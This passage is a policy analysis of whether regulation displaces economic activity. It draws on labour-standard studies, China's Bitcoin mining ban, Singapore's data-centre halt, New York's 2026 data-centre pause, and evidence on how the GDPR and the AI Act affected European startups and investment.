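A rule can make it more expensive for a company to leave a country as well as to stay. Gerda Dewit, Holger Görg and Catia Montagna found in 2009 that less foreign direct investment flowed out of countries with stricter employment protection. They call this an anchorage effect. A company that wants to move production abroad first has to dismiss its workers at home, and strict dismissal rules make that more expensive.

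A dismissal law can keep existing firms in place while discouraging new ones from coming. Suppose the law will cost a manufacturer $20 million over five years if it stays, but it must pay $30 million in severance immediately if it closes its factory. The manufacturer stays, even if it could move its machines for free. A new company with no staff owes no severance, so it can avoid the law by opening elsewhere.

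Kamata's 2023 study offers some support for anchorage, the idea that strict rules at home discourage firms from investing abroad. Countries where hiring and firing was one standard deviation more flexible had about 7.9% more investment abroad. The study found no statistically significant effect of home-country rules on the stock of FDI using its other three measures, so the evidence for anchorage is weaker than the evidence that loose rules attract foreign firms.

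Most proposed AI limits would not make it harder for developers to leave. A developer required to test its models before release would face no penalty for leaving unless the government added one.

### Do governments copy one another's cuts?

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tended to cut their labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

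Davies and Vadlamannati used an index that Mosley and Uno built from 37 kinds of violation of collective labour rights. It covers both what the law allows and what observers recorded in practice. For each country and year, they calculated the average score of all other countries, giving more weight to larger economies. They then tested whether the country's own score followed that average.

*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), an earlier version that covered 148 countries, estimated that a country would lower its standards by 0.41 points if all other countries lowered theirs by one point. If outside pressure lowered standards everywhere by one point, each country would cut another 0.41 points in response to the others, then 0.17 in response to those cuts, and so on, for a total fall of about 1.7 points. Competition would make the fall considerably larger,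 but each round of responses within a year would be smaller than the last. Weaker standards may also persist, so the fall over several years could be greater.

A fall of one standard deviation in other countries' labour standards was associated with a 3.8% fall in a country's own. The fall was 5.1% among countries with weak standards. Among those with stronger standards, only enforcement responded, falling by 0.8%. In the main version of the test, laws considered on their own did not respond significantly. Countries that had ratified the conventions on union rights and collective bargaining had better laws but worse practice, so some governments may have passed the laws without enforcing them.

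These findings depend heavily on how Davies and Vadlamannati treated events that affected all countries at once. They assumed a steady trend over time. When they let each year have its own effect, the relationship reversed, and countries appeared to raise their standards when others cut them. They argue that this alternative is biased because each country is compared with an average that excludes its own score, so strict countries automatically face lower averages than lax ones. The objection is reasonable, but a steady trend cannot account for a sudden shared shock. If a debt crisis led many governments to suppress unions in the same year, they could appear to be copying each other.

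In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) found no race to the bottom in labour standards among countries competing for exports. They used Mosley's data on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another dataset on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. They treated countries as close competitors if they exported similar products, and gave more weight to those that exported more.

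They also looked only at cases where competitors' practices had worsened, because a correlation between countries' standards could equally come from improvements spreading. Neither dataset showed a significant response. They also found no sign of regulatory chill, where governments hold back improvements for fear of losing business. One version of the test showed a weak race to the bottom, but it used product categories so broad that they grouped wood with steel.

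The two sets of results can both be right, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test whether countries compete for investment. Olney found OECD countries undercutting one another's employment protection, which supports the idea that such competition exists.

Im and McLaren offer a model of why competition might erode standards in some places and not in others. In it, companies split production into tasks and do each one where it is cheapest. Workers value better working conditions, but these increase the labour that each task requires. Opening to trade raises incomes, which leads people to want better conditions. It also gives governments a reason to be strict, because foreign customers bear part of the cost.

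How much of the cost they bear depends on who else could do the work. Suppose a new standard increases the labour needed for every task by 1%. In a country that does not trade, wages fall by 1%. If the country trades in a group of *N* similar-sized countries, each good at different tasks, its wages fall by only

ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N* percent

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when one country's workers can more easily replace another's. If ρ is 0.5, wages fall by 0.75% in a group of two countries and by 0.55% in a group of eleven.

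The result changes if ten of the eleven countries are good at exactly the same tasks. When one of those ten tightens its rules alone, its wages fall by about 0.99%, because customers can get the same work from the other nine. Its government therefore has almost no reason to set stricter standards than it would without trade. As more identical competitors join, standards fall towards that no-trade level, which is above zero, but never below it.

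By this logic, China's entry into world trade should have weakened standards in Mexico, which competed with it for similar factories, while Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada should have strengthened them. Im and McLaren acknowledge that no one can prove causation in such a case. In their companion study of bargaining rights, *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (2023), they found little evidence that globalisation had strengthened or weakened those rights.

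### How governments can compete over investment that barely moves

Governments might cut core rights to attract investors even if investors mostly don't care about those rights. Davies and Vadlamannati note that a race to the bottom requires only that politicians believe investment will respond. India's government, for example, began cutting regulation in 2014 because it expected that rising in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking would attract more FDI.

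When countries compete by weakening their labour standards, the effect of those standards on investment can be hard to see. Suppose two countries each have rules that cost a factory $10 million. If only one cut the cost to $8 million, it would gain several factories. But the other quickly makes the same cut, so no factory moves. A researcher who looks at investment sees no response, although the fear of losing factories has weakened the rules in both countries.

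Averages can also mislead when only a few projects are sensitive to labour rules. If 95 of every 100 foreign projects go where the customers or minerals are, labour rules will have little effect on total FDI. A labour minister may still hear mainly about the other five, because their owners threaten to go elsewhere.

The evidence that investors respond to labour standards is strongest for dismissal rules in rich countries, where the effect may be substantial. There is little sign that weak core labour rights attract investors anywhere. The evidence that governments copy one another's cuts to labour standards is suggestive when they compete for investment and weak when they compete for exports.

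### Applying this to AI limits

A government that wants to predict whether a rule will drive activity elsewhere should compare the rule's cost with the differences in other costs between locations. Suppose a company plans a data centre, and electricity at its second-choice site would cost $40 million more over the life of the building. A reporting rule that costs $5 million at the first site won't change the decision. But if the first site requires the company to buy cleaner power for an extra $60 million and the second doesn't, the company will choose the second.

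The labour studies cannot narrow the range estimated from film production, 0.25 to 2.2% of activity for each percentage point of cost, because the OECD's dismissal score combines notice periods, severance pay and other requirements, and nobody can convert a point on that scale into a share of a firm's costs. The studies do support the idea that the response varies greatly with how easily the activity can move. An AI company that needs an office near its customers resembles the supermarket chain, while one that rents computers for a training run resembles the exporter of car parts.

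Im and McLaren's model suggests that a race to the bottom is more likely among places that offer nearly the same thing, such as neighbouring American states with similar land and electricity prices that compete for data centres. A state that tightens its rules alone can pass little of the cost on to customers, so its legislators will feel more pressure to relax them than those of a state with an unusual advantage.

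If governments retreat from regulating AI, they may do so without changing the law. Repealing an AI law would embarrass the legislature that passed it, but the legislature can leave the regulator with too few staff to investigate anyone. Researchers looking for a race to the bottom should therefore count inspections, investigations, fines and exemptions as well as laws.

A firm has little reason to leave a country whose strict AI law nobody enforces. If no company moves in the first few years, the law may be cheap to obey or the country may have other attractions, but companies may also not be obeying the law.

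## What happened when governments stopped digital activity on their territory?

Governments have halted some digital activities abruptly, which makes the consequences easier to date than those of labour rules, which tend to change slowly and which employers can often ignore. American regulators began applying securities law to sales of digital tokens in 2017, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and New York paused permits for large data centres in July 2026. Activity grew elsewhere after each of the first three limits, but the limits caused only part of that growth.

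### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. They need specialised computers, cheap electricity and an internet connection. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where miners are located using data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

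China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021, and its recorded share of the world total fell to zero. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that between the end of April and the end of August, the US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%.

These shares exaggerate how much mining moved, because the computing power used for mining worldwide fell by 38% in June. If the total before the ban was 100 units, 62 were left. American miners had 16.8 of those units, so their share would have risen to about 27% even if they had added no machines.

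Rauchs then describes a 20% "bounceback" in July and August, which can be read in two ways. If the total rose by 20% from its low point, it reached about 74 units, and a third of the lost computing had returned within two months. If it regained 20 of the original 100 units, it reached 82, and just over half had returned. Either way, American mining grew by only roughly 57 to 73%, although its share of the total more than doubled. In early October, Rauchs expected all or nearly all of the lost computing to be back soon.

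A full recovery within about half a year suggests a displacement rate near 100%. Some of the new computing would have arrived anyway, because Bitcoin's price rose between July and October, making mining more profitable. Bitcoin's design also encourages replacement. The network issues about the same number of new coins however many machines are mining, so when 38% of the computing disappears, each remaining machine eventually earns about 61% more coins (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61). Miners elsewhere would have had a reason to expand even if every machine in China had been scrapped. AI developers don't compete for a fixed total reward. If one developer stops, its rivals may gain some customers, but total spending on AI can also fall.

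China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows it dropping from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the US share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. About 30 percentage points of the decline between September 2019 and August 2021 therefore came before the ban and should not be attributed to it. However, no gradual trend explains the sudden fall in June 2021, when the world lost 38% of its mining in a month.

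Mining in China did not really stop, either. The four pools represented only about 37% of the network, and miners could disguise their locations. Ireland and Germany together had about 9% of recorded mining in August 2021, but Rauchs found little or no evidence that mining had grown there and thought miners were probably routing their connections through those countries. The Cambridge centre's 2022 update put China back at about a fifth of the world total from September 2021, which suggested widespread covert mining.

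If the total had returned to 100 units, with 20 of them in China, China would have lost 18 units instead of 38, and other countries would have gained 18. The displacement rate would still be 100%, but less than half as much mining would have moved. The ban therefore reduced mining in China less than the first data suggested, and it pushed less mining abroad.

### Singapore's halt and the growth of Johor

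Singapore's data centres could use 200 megawatts (MW) of electricity in 2015 and over 1,000 MW by 2020, according to Lim in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. They used about 7% of the country's electricity supply. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. It reopened applications in 2022, but offered only 80 MW.

Singapore still rations new capacity. Its digital ministry told parliament in March that there was no fixed upper limit, but it allocated new capacity mainly through competitive calls for applications (MDDI, 2026). Johor's growth since 2022 is therefore a response to continued scarcity as well as to the original halt.

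Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, had 10 MW of operating data centre capacity in 2021 and over 900 MW at the end of 2025. By the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 MW, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

Some estimates are higher because analysts often include data centres that do not exist yet. The research firm DC Byte (2024) put Johor's total at over 1,500 MW in February 2024, including early-stage projects, and its *Data Centres in Johor* shows that most of that total was still in development. In 2026 only about a quarter of Johor's 4,198 MW was operating, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. Operators had also overestimated their needs. Lim reports that they had requested over 1,200 MW of electricity but were using only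 slightly more than 600 MW in June 2025.

DC Byte attributes much of Johor's growth to Singapore's halt, and the early history supports this. Singapore's government promoted Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam as places to expand. Keppel, which is linked to Singapore's government, built Johor's first large modern data centre in 2021, and other operators followed. Some of the displacement was therefore deliberate, because Singapore wanted to remain the region's business hub without supplying all of the electricity.

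Johor would have attracted data centres without the halt, though. Its electricity costs about half as much as Singapore's, and operators could receive full exemptions from some taxes. In 2023 the state-owned power company introduced a faster way to connect data centres. Chinese companies had also been looking to Southeast Asia since the trade war with the United States began in 2018. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is now the biggest customer of Chinese operators in Johor.

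Batam, which is also close to Singapore and stood to gain from the same halt, grew much more slowly than Johor. One operator had bought land in both places but built in Johor first because approvals were quicker there. The halt created demand for sites outside Singapore, but local policy helped determine where that demand went.

The displacement rate depends on how much data centre capacity Singapore would have added without the restrictions. It added about 160 MW a year between 2015 and 2020, and at that pace it would have added roughly another 1,040 MW by mid-2026. The capacity it lost could be lower, because it did approve some data centres, or higher, because demand for AI took off after 2022.

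| Share of Johor's 1,110 MW caused by Singapore's limits | Displaced capacity | Displacement rate, if Singapore lost 1,040 MW |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 278 MW | 27% |
| Half | 555 MW | 53% |
| All | 1,110 MW | 107% |

The top and bottom rows both look unlikely. A quarter seems low because Johor had almost no large data centres before Singapore's halt, but cheap power and Chinese demand make it hard to attribute all of the growth to it. About half is a reasonable guess, although nobody has measured it.

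In 2026 Singapore provisionally awarded another 200 MW of data centre capacity, far less than applicants wanted. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, where only 0.7% of rental space was vacant, according to Business Today. The forecast is plausible because the applicants had already shown that they wanted capacity in the area.

Rules in Johor have also become stricter as its data centre industry has grown. In early 2026 residents protested against dust from a construction site and the water that data centres would use. Weeks later, Malaysia's prime minister announced a stop to new applications for data centres unrelated to AI. Johor now also penalises operators that use less than 85% of the power they said they would need. A place that attracts an activity because of its loose rules may tighten them once residents see the drawbacks.

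### Token sales after the American warning

In an initial coin offering, a new venture raises money by selling digital tokens online. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report concluding that tokens sold by an online investment fund called the DAO were securities, like shares. The same reasoning applied to many other offerings. The report warned sellers that the SEC might use existing law to act against unregistered sales, and the agency soon did.

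This limit was only partly territorial, because American securities law can also apply to a foreign company that sells to Americans. A venture that moved to Switzerland could not fully escape the law unless it also turned away American buyers.

*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Using difference-in-differences, it found that after July 2017 Europe's monthly count rose by 13.88 more than the other regions' average. That is a large increase compared with Europe's previous average of 2.6 a month, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 27.

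Most of that difference comes from Europe's head start in a worldwide boom. Europe had 109 of the 254 offerings (43%) before the SEC's report and 1,008 of 2,022 (50%) afterwards. The monthly number of offerings outside Europe grew about 5.4-fold. The same growth would have taken Europe from 2.6 offerings a month to about 14, but it reached 18.7. The extra growth was therefore about 4.6 offerings a month, a third of the main estimate.

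Even 4.6 may be too high, because the comparison counts the extra European offerings twice if they would otherwise have taken place in other regions. The rise in Europe's share from 43 to 50% amounts to about 140 offerings over four and a half years, or 2.6 a month. Sharma and colleagues also used models better suited to proportional growth and still found a statistically significant increase, so some offerings do seem to have shifted to Europe.

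It is harder to show that the SEC caused this change, because other governments' policies may also have contributed. Switzerland's regulator published guidance for token sellers during the boom, and Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein passed laws to attract them. China banned token sales in September 2017, two months after the SEC's report. When Sharma and colleagues excluded six popular European locations, including Switzerland, Malta and the United Kingdom, the estimate fell from 13.88 to 5.66.

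The analysis was also repeated as if each of the other regions had been the one affected, and Europe had by far the largest increase. This is mildly reassuring, but with eight regions, Europe had a one in eight chance of coming first by luck.

In the same test, North American offerings increased by about 1.3 a month compared with other regions. American offerings might have grown faster without the SEC's report, but the study does not measure a reduction in the United States, so it cannot provide a displacement rate.

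The study usually assigned each venture to the country where it was legally registered, so an offering recorded in Europe does not necessarily mean that people or work moved there. A team in California could register a company in Switzerland and keep working in California. This could make supervision harder for the SEC, but California would lose few jobs.

Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that after one country restricted token sales, sales rose elsewhere in the short term. Together, the two studies make some displacement likely, but they don't show that most American token sales moved to Europe.

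### New York's pause on large data centres

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres of 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the state completes a review of their effects on electricity, water, air quality and nearby communities. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

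The order does not cover applications that the state had already judged complete or projects that need only local permits. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) adds that the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

The state legislature had passed its own bill in June, which would pause projects of 20 MW or more for one year. The lower threshold would stop few additional projects, because only one planned project is between 20 and 50 MW, according to Galaxy Research's *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State's Leverage With Developers* (2026). But the bill would also impose lasting requirements on renewable energy, labour standards and payments to local communities. It was on its way to the governor in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium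 Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

Opponents of New York's data center pause immediately predicted that it would displace activity. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that investment and jobs would "flow elsewhere", according to Chu. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports that a Long Island business association made the same prediction and that the head of a national plumbers' and pipefitters' union criticised the pause. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*).

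Hochul and environmental groups answer that the state needs time to protect residents from higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies. That could be true even if the industry's prediction is right. If a data centre goes to Pennsylvania instead, New York loses the construction jobs but also avoids the demand on its grid, which may be what its residents want.

The warning about China is weaker, because a developer that cannot build in New York can look in other American states, where the same federal law would apply to the computing. China would gain an advantage only if the pause reduced or delayed total American capacity, and New York is a minor location for data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that the state has not attracted the largest ones.

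The number of projects at stake is also uncertain. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centres to New York's grid. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the state's planned projects, many of them at an early stage, at $10 billion, which would be only about $0.8 million per MW if spread over all 12,000 MW. Galaxy Research reports that the state wants negotiations over community contributions to start near $1 million per MW, and the contribution could hardly exceed the cost of the building. The $10 billion must therefore cover far fewer projects than the grid requests do. Many of the data centres in those requests might never have been built in New York anyway, where electricity prices are among the highest in the country.

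By early December 2026, no project was publicly known to have left New York because of the pause. One of the largest, a 500 MW facility that Stream Data Centers wants to build in Genesee County in western New York, is still going forward, though Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* describes it as still under dispute in December. The $142 million sale of land to Stream may still fall through, but the day after Hochul signed the order, Ashley (2026) reported in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* that it would proceed, with a final deadline in March.

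Five months is too short a time to conclude that projects will stay. A developer may choose Ohio for a project it never announced in New York. Others may wait, because starting again elsewhere would mean finding land and joining another queue for electricity, which could take longer than the pause. If they build in New York in 2028 instead of 2027, the pause will have delayed the activity without displacing it.

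New York's requirements after the pause could matter more. Hochul wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centres. At $1 million per MW, a 250 MW project would also enter negotiations facing a $250 million contribution. Galaxy Research suggests that developers may pay if they badly need the electricity, or go to friendlier states if they don't. Its parent company owns a data centre campus in Texas and could benefit if developers left New York.

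Developers may find fewer states that welcome data centres. By July 2026, more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered pauses, and at least 14 states had considered statewide limits, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). DC Byte's *What New York's Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* reports that Arizona and Illinois have removed tax incentives and that Virginia introduced a tax on data centres' electricity use in July. If other states follow New York, its pause could reduce construction elsewhere as well. But Maine's governor vetoed a similar pause because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

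### Why these activities could move

Bitcoin miners could move because their machines were portable, and many had moved them before. Rauchs reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, as miners brought their equipment from Xinjiang to use cheap hydropower. After the ban, they could send the same machines to Kazakhstan or Texas.

Singapore and New York restricted new capacity, so developers had no finished buildings to abandon. Singapore's halt did not apply to existing data centres, so their operators had no reason to leave. Token sellers also had little to move, because registering a company abroad is mostly paperwork.

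None of these activities depended much on nearby customers. The Bitcoin network pays a miner the same amount in any country, and investors can buy tokens online. Location matters more for data centres, because distance delays the data they send. Lim reports that many services for Singaporean customers need to be within 50 to 100 kilometres, which helps to explain why the spillover went to Johor rather than somewhere with even cheaper electricity. Privacy laws that restrict data transfers abroad can also keep data centres in the same country as their customers.

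Mines and data centres also had weak local ties, because they need few permanent staff once they are running and their owners can usually hire technicians elsewhere. Data centres benefit from being near one another, since they can share network connections and suppliers, but operators who moved from Singapore to Johor gave up little because Johor was close enough to remain part of Singapore's cluster.

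The nearest AI equivalent is a new data centre for training models. Training doesn't require a fast connection to customers, so developers can build farther away than the operators who left Singapore could. They have less choice of location for data centres that handle users' requests when speed matters. None of these four limits required a company to move a large research staff.

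## Have data and AI rules moved companies and capital so far?

Few venture-backed European startups move abroad, and hardly any leave completely. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) estimate in *New evidence on startup relocation* that 3.3 to 4.3% relocate, and that 97% of those keep some operations at home. The study, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covered almost 17,000 startups. Almost three quarters of those that moved went to the United States, according to Science|Business.

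Critics often blame two EU laws for driving companies and capital elsewhere. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Both laws apply mainly according to where a company's customers are, so a startup that moves from Berlin to Boston still has to comply if it wants European customers.

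Even if these two laws had caused every relocation, they would have moved at most 4.3% of venture-backed startups. They probably caused far fewer, since comparable startups without venture capital face the same laws and only 0.3 to 0.5% of them relocate. Investors seem to account for much of the difference, because American funds often want the companies they back to be based in the United States. But these funds also look for companies that could grow quickly, and some of those might have moved without the funding.

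The rate also varies widely within the EU, from 1.9% in Italy and Spain to 8.8% in Bulgaria and 14.9% in Romania. The GDPR applies in all four countries, so it cannot explain why Romanian startups are almost eight times as likely to move as Italian ones. The GDPR could still have raised the rate across the EU, but a comparison between member countries would not show that.

### Why some estimates are much higher

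Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness puts the share of scaleups that relocate at about 10%, according to the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026). Scaleups are young companies that have already raised a lot of money or grown quickly. Nearly 30% of European startups worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021.

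These numbers are compatible with about 4% of all venture-backed startups moving, if the ones that move are more likely to succeed. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 startups move abroad. If 20 of those 40 become scaleups, along with 180 of the 960 that stayed, then 10% of the 200 scaleups have moved.

An earlier study supports this explanation. *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, a summary from the Munich research centre CEFS, reports that 6% of 11,000 venture-backed European startups relocated, but these accounted for 17% of the group's total value. The average startup that moved was therefore worth about 3.2 times as much as the average startup that stayed. Most moved when they were very young, so much of that value probably came later. American funding may have helped them grow, or American investors may have been good at choosing startups that were likely to succeed.

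A startup can also "relocate" without moving any employees. For example, an American fund may require it to set up a parent company in Delaware to own its European business. Only about three quarters of chief executives move when their startups relocate. Domnick and colleagues argue that a move like this can even benefit the home country, if the company uses the foreign money to expand there.

### What founders who left gave as their reasons

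For the European Investment Bank's study, the consultancy EY contacted 440 companies, most of which had started in the EU and moved abroad, and used interviews with founders and executives from 71 of them. Fifty-five of the 71 had gone to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom. They moved mainly for access to customers and funding. The most important immediate trigger was American investors' preference for US-based companies. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked the company to move.

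Regulation was another reason. Founders complained that the GDPR was expensive to comply with and legally uncertain, and that the AI Act would slow experiments. But many of their complaints were about differences between member states' tax, labour and company laws, which make it hard to expand from one EU country to another. A single EU-wide rule could reduce that problem, even if it were strict.

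All 71 companies had moved only partially and kept technical and research staff in the EU. Most had hired a sales team abroad, and often one or more founders had gone there temporarily to meet investors and customers. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell.

The AI Act can explain few of these moves. The bank looked mainly for companies that relocated between 2010 and 2024, and the Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025. Some founders may have left after the Act was proposed in 2021 because they expected it to be burdensome, but earlier moves could not have been a response to it.

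Interviews with companies that left cannot show how many departures a rule caused, because companies that stayed may have the same complaints. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a business federation's finding that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms consider regulatory obstacles and paperwork their greatest challenge. Most of those firms have presumably stayed.

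To measure a rule's effect on departures, researchers would need to know how often similar companies leave with and without it. If 50 out of 1,000 startups leave under a strict rule, and 40 out of 1,000 similar startups leave without it, the rule has caused about 10 departures. An interviewer who spoke only to the 50 founders who left under the rule might hear all of them mention it, and could easily conclude that it had caused all 50 departures.

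The bank acknowledges that its sample is not representative, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies move and which parts of the business they leave behind than of how many would have stayed under different laws.

### American investors after the GDPR

Venture funding allows a better test, because researchers can compare deals before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, in places with and without it. Jia and colleagues studied 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 in the United States and 24 European countries, including the United Kingdom. They found that after the GDPR took effect, European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American deals led by European investors. European deals led by European investors fell by about 13% relative to American deals led by American investors, but this estimate was only weakly significant.

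American-led deals fell by about 25% for startups that depended heavily on data and 15% for others, which makes it more likely that the GDPR was responsible. The fall was also larger for startups that had never raised money before. An investor who already knows a company can more easily judge whether it complies with a complicated new law.

Part of the effect was temporary. Deals involving American investors fell by up to 26% in the first ten months, but the drop had narrowed to about 15% by the end of 2019. Some American investors kept investing in Europe by joining more deals led by Europeans, who could check compliance more easily.

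Jia and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced American investment in European startups by about $1.6 billion a year. Their data imply that startups in the 24 countries raised roughly $33 billion a year, so the loss was about 5%. They did not trace where investors put the money instead. Even if all of it had gone to American startups, it would have increased the American total of about $134 billion by only about 1%, which would be hard to notice. The displacement rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%.

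In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method, triple difference. Like difference-in-differences, it compares Europe with the United States before and after the GDPR, but it also checks whether the gap between them changed more in industries that rely heavily on data than in those that don't. Suppose European deals fall by 25 percentage points relative to American ones in data-heavy industries, and by 10 points in other industries. A general European slump could explain the 10 points shared by both groups, so the estimated effect of the GDPR is only the remaining 15.

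In data-heavy European industries, Jin and colleagues found a relative fall of 19.2% in deals that involved American investors but no European ones. This figure leaves out deals that Americans and Europeans made together, so it does not measure the change in total American investment.

The triple difference would double-count any switch by American investors from European advertising startups to European battery makers. It could also understate the effect, because the GDPR imposes some costs on industries that use little data and on American startups with European customers. But it deals with the most obvious objection to the earlier version, that something other than the GDPR was hurting the European economy after 2018.

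An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), estimated a larger effect, a 26.1% fall in EU financing rounds. It covered the short run, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply the law.

Together, these studies are good evidence that a market-based data rule can divert investment even when it moves few companies. A startup in Paris usually finds its first customers in Europe, so it must pay to comply with the GDPR from the start, while a startup in Texas can put off that cost until it expands to Europe. An investor may therefore prefer the Texas startup, even though the same law applies to both once they sell in Europe.

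### New AI startups after the AI Act proposal

The same reasoning suggests that, even before the AI Act took effect, it could have discouraged people from founding AI companies in Europe. In a survey by KI Verband, a German AI industry association, 73% of venture capital investors expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. These investors have an interest in lighter rules and their prediction may be wrong, but those who believe it may still act on it.

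Records of more than 55,000 AI startups in the business database Crunchbase are consistent with AI rules driving activity elsewhere. After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI startups in the EU fell relative to the number in the United States. The difference is statistically significant and remains when the comparison includes other parts of the world.

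The timing makes it hard to know how much of this the AI Act caused. The data run to 2023, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine, European energy prices had soared and the release of ChatGPT had set off an AI boom centred on California. Each of these affected Europe and the United States differently, so any of them could have widened the gap.

A relative fall also doesn't show that founders went elsewhere. If the EU had 100 new AI startups a year before the proposal and 110 afterwards, while the United States went from 100 to 150, the EU would have fallen behind even though its own number rose. Some Europeans who might otherwise have founded startups in the EU may have founded them abroad, and others may have stayed in their jobs.

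The relocation rates do not include companies that founders started abroad, because those companies never moved. The European Investment Bank interviewed some EU residents who had set up their companies outside the EU from the start, for much the same reasons as those who moved later. Many then opened an EU office for technical work, which left them with a structure similar to that of the relocated companies, with the head office abroad and engineers in Europe.

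### Why patents seem to show the opposite

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) found no fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the AI Act proposal or the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. The study used data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. In core AI technologies, EU applications in 2021 were 97.9% higher than their 2016–2020 average, while American applications were 78.6% higher.

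This is a weak test of the AI Act because the Act was only proposed in 2021, and companies had probably done most of the research behind those applications before then. The EU also combined the Act with large subsidies for computer chips and digital research, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two. When they compared the EU with a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match its earlier record, the difference was not statistically significant.

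For the GDPR, they looked at patents in computer security and encryption. EU applications grew by 22.6% and American ones by 47.4%. The result reversed among patents they considered high-quality, which grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. To qualify, a patent needed applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. This is a questionable measure of quality, since a team from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands would qualify but a team from three American states would not.

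Privacy technology is also an odd place to look for harm from a privacy law, because the GDPR gives companies a reason to buy better encryption and so may benefit the people who invent it. Any harm is more likely among businesses that depend on collecting personal data, such as online advertisers.

#### The supposed inflow of inventors

Tomić and Dragičević also challenge the idea that Europe is losing its AI researchers to the United States. They divided credit for each patent among its contributors, then compared where the inventors lived with where the organisations applying for the patents were based. In 2022, inventors living in the United States accounted for 98.3 AI patents with EU applicants, while inventors living in the EU accounted for 76.6 with American applicants. Tomić and Dragičević interpret the difference of 21.7 as a net flow of talent to Europe.

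But these figures don't show anyone moving. If a German company opens a laboratory in California and hires Americans, their patents count as a flow of talent to Europe, although the company has placed research in the United States. A French researcher who moves to California to work for an American company isn't counted, because the inventor and the applicant then both count as American.

The total favours Europe, but its advantage shrank from 47.4 patents in 2018 to less than half that in 2022. Over the same period, patents by inventors in the EU for American applicants more than doubled, from 33.5 to 76.6.

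#### The 2% estimate

The study estimates that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and American spending on research and development as a share of the economy. It uses data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. The 95% confidence interval, −4.0% to 9.7%, includes zero but rules out regulation as the main cause if the method is sound.

The main problem is that the study measures regulation with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers things like licensing requirements and state ownership of companies. A country could score well on this index and still have a very strict AI law. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the GDPR or the AI Act.

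The calculation also treats the supply of venture capital as a separate cause, responsible for 12% of the gap. If the GDPR discouraged American investors, as Jin and colleagues found, some of that 12% may be due to regulation. The six estimated shares add up to about 155% because they overlap, so none of them reliably measures the effect of changing one EU policy.

#### A patent study with the opposite result

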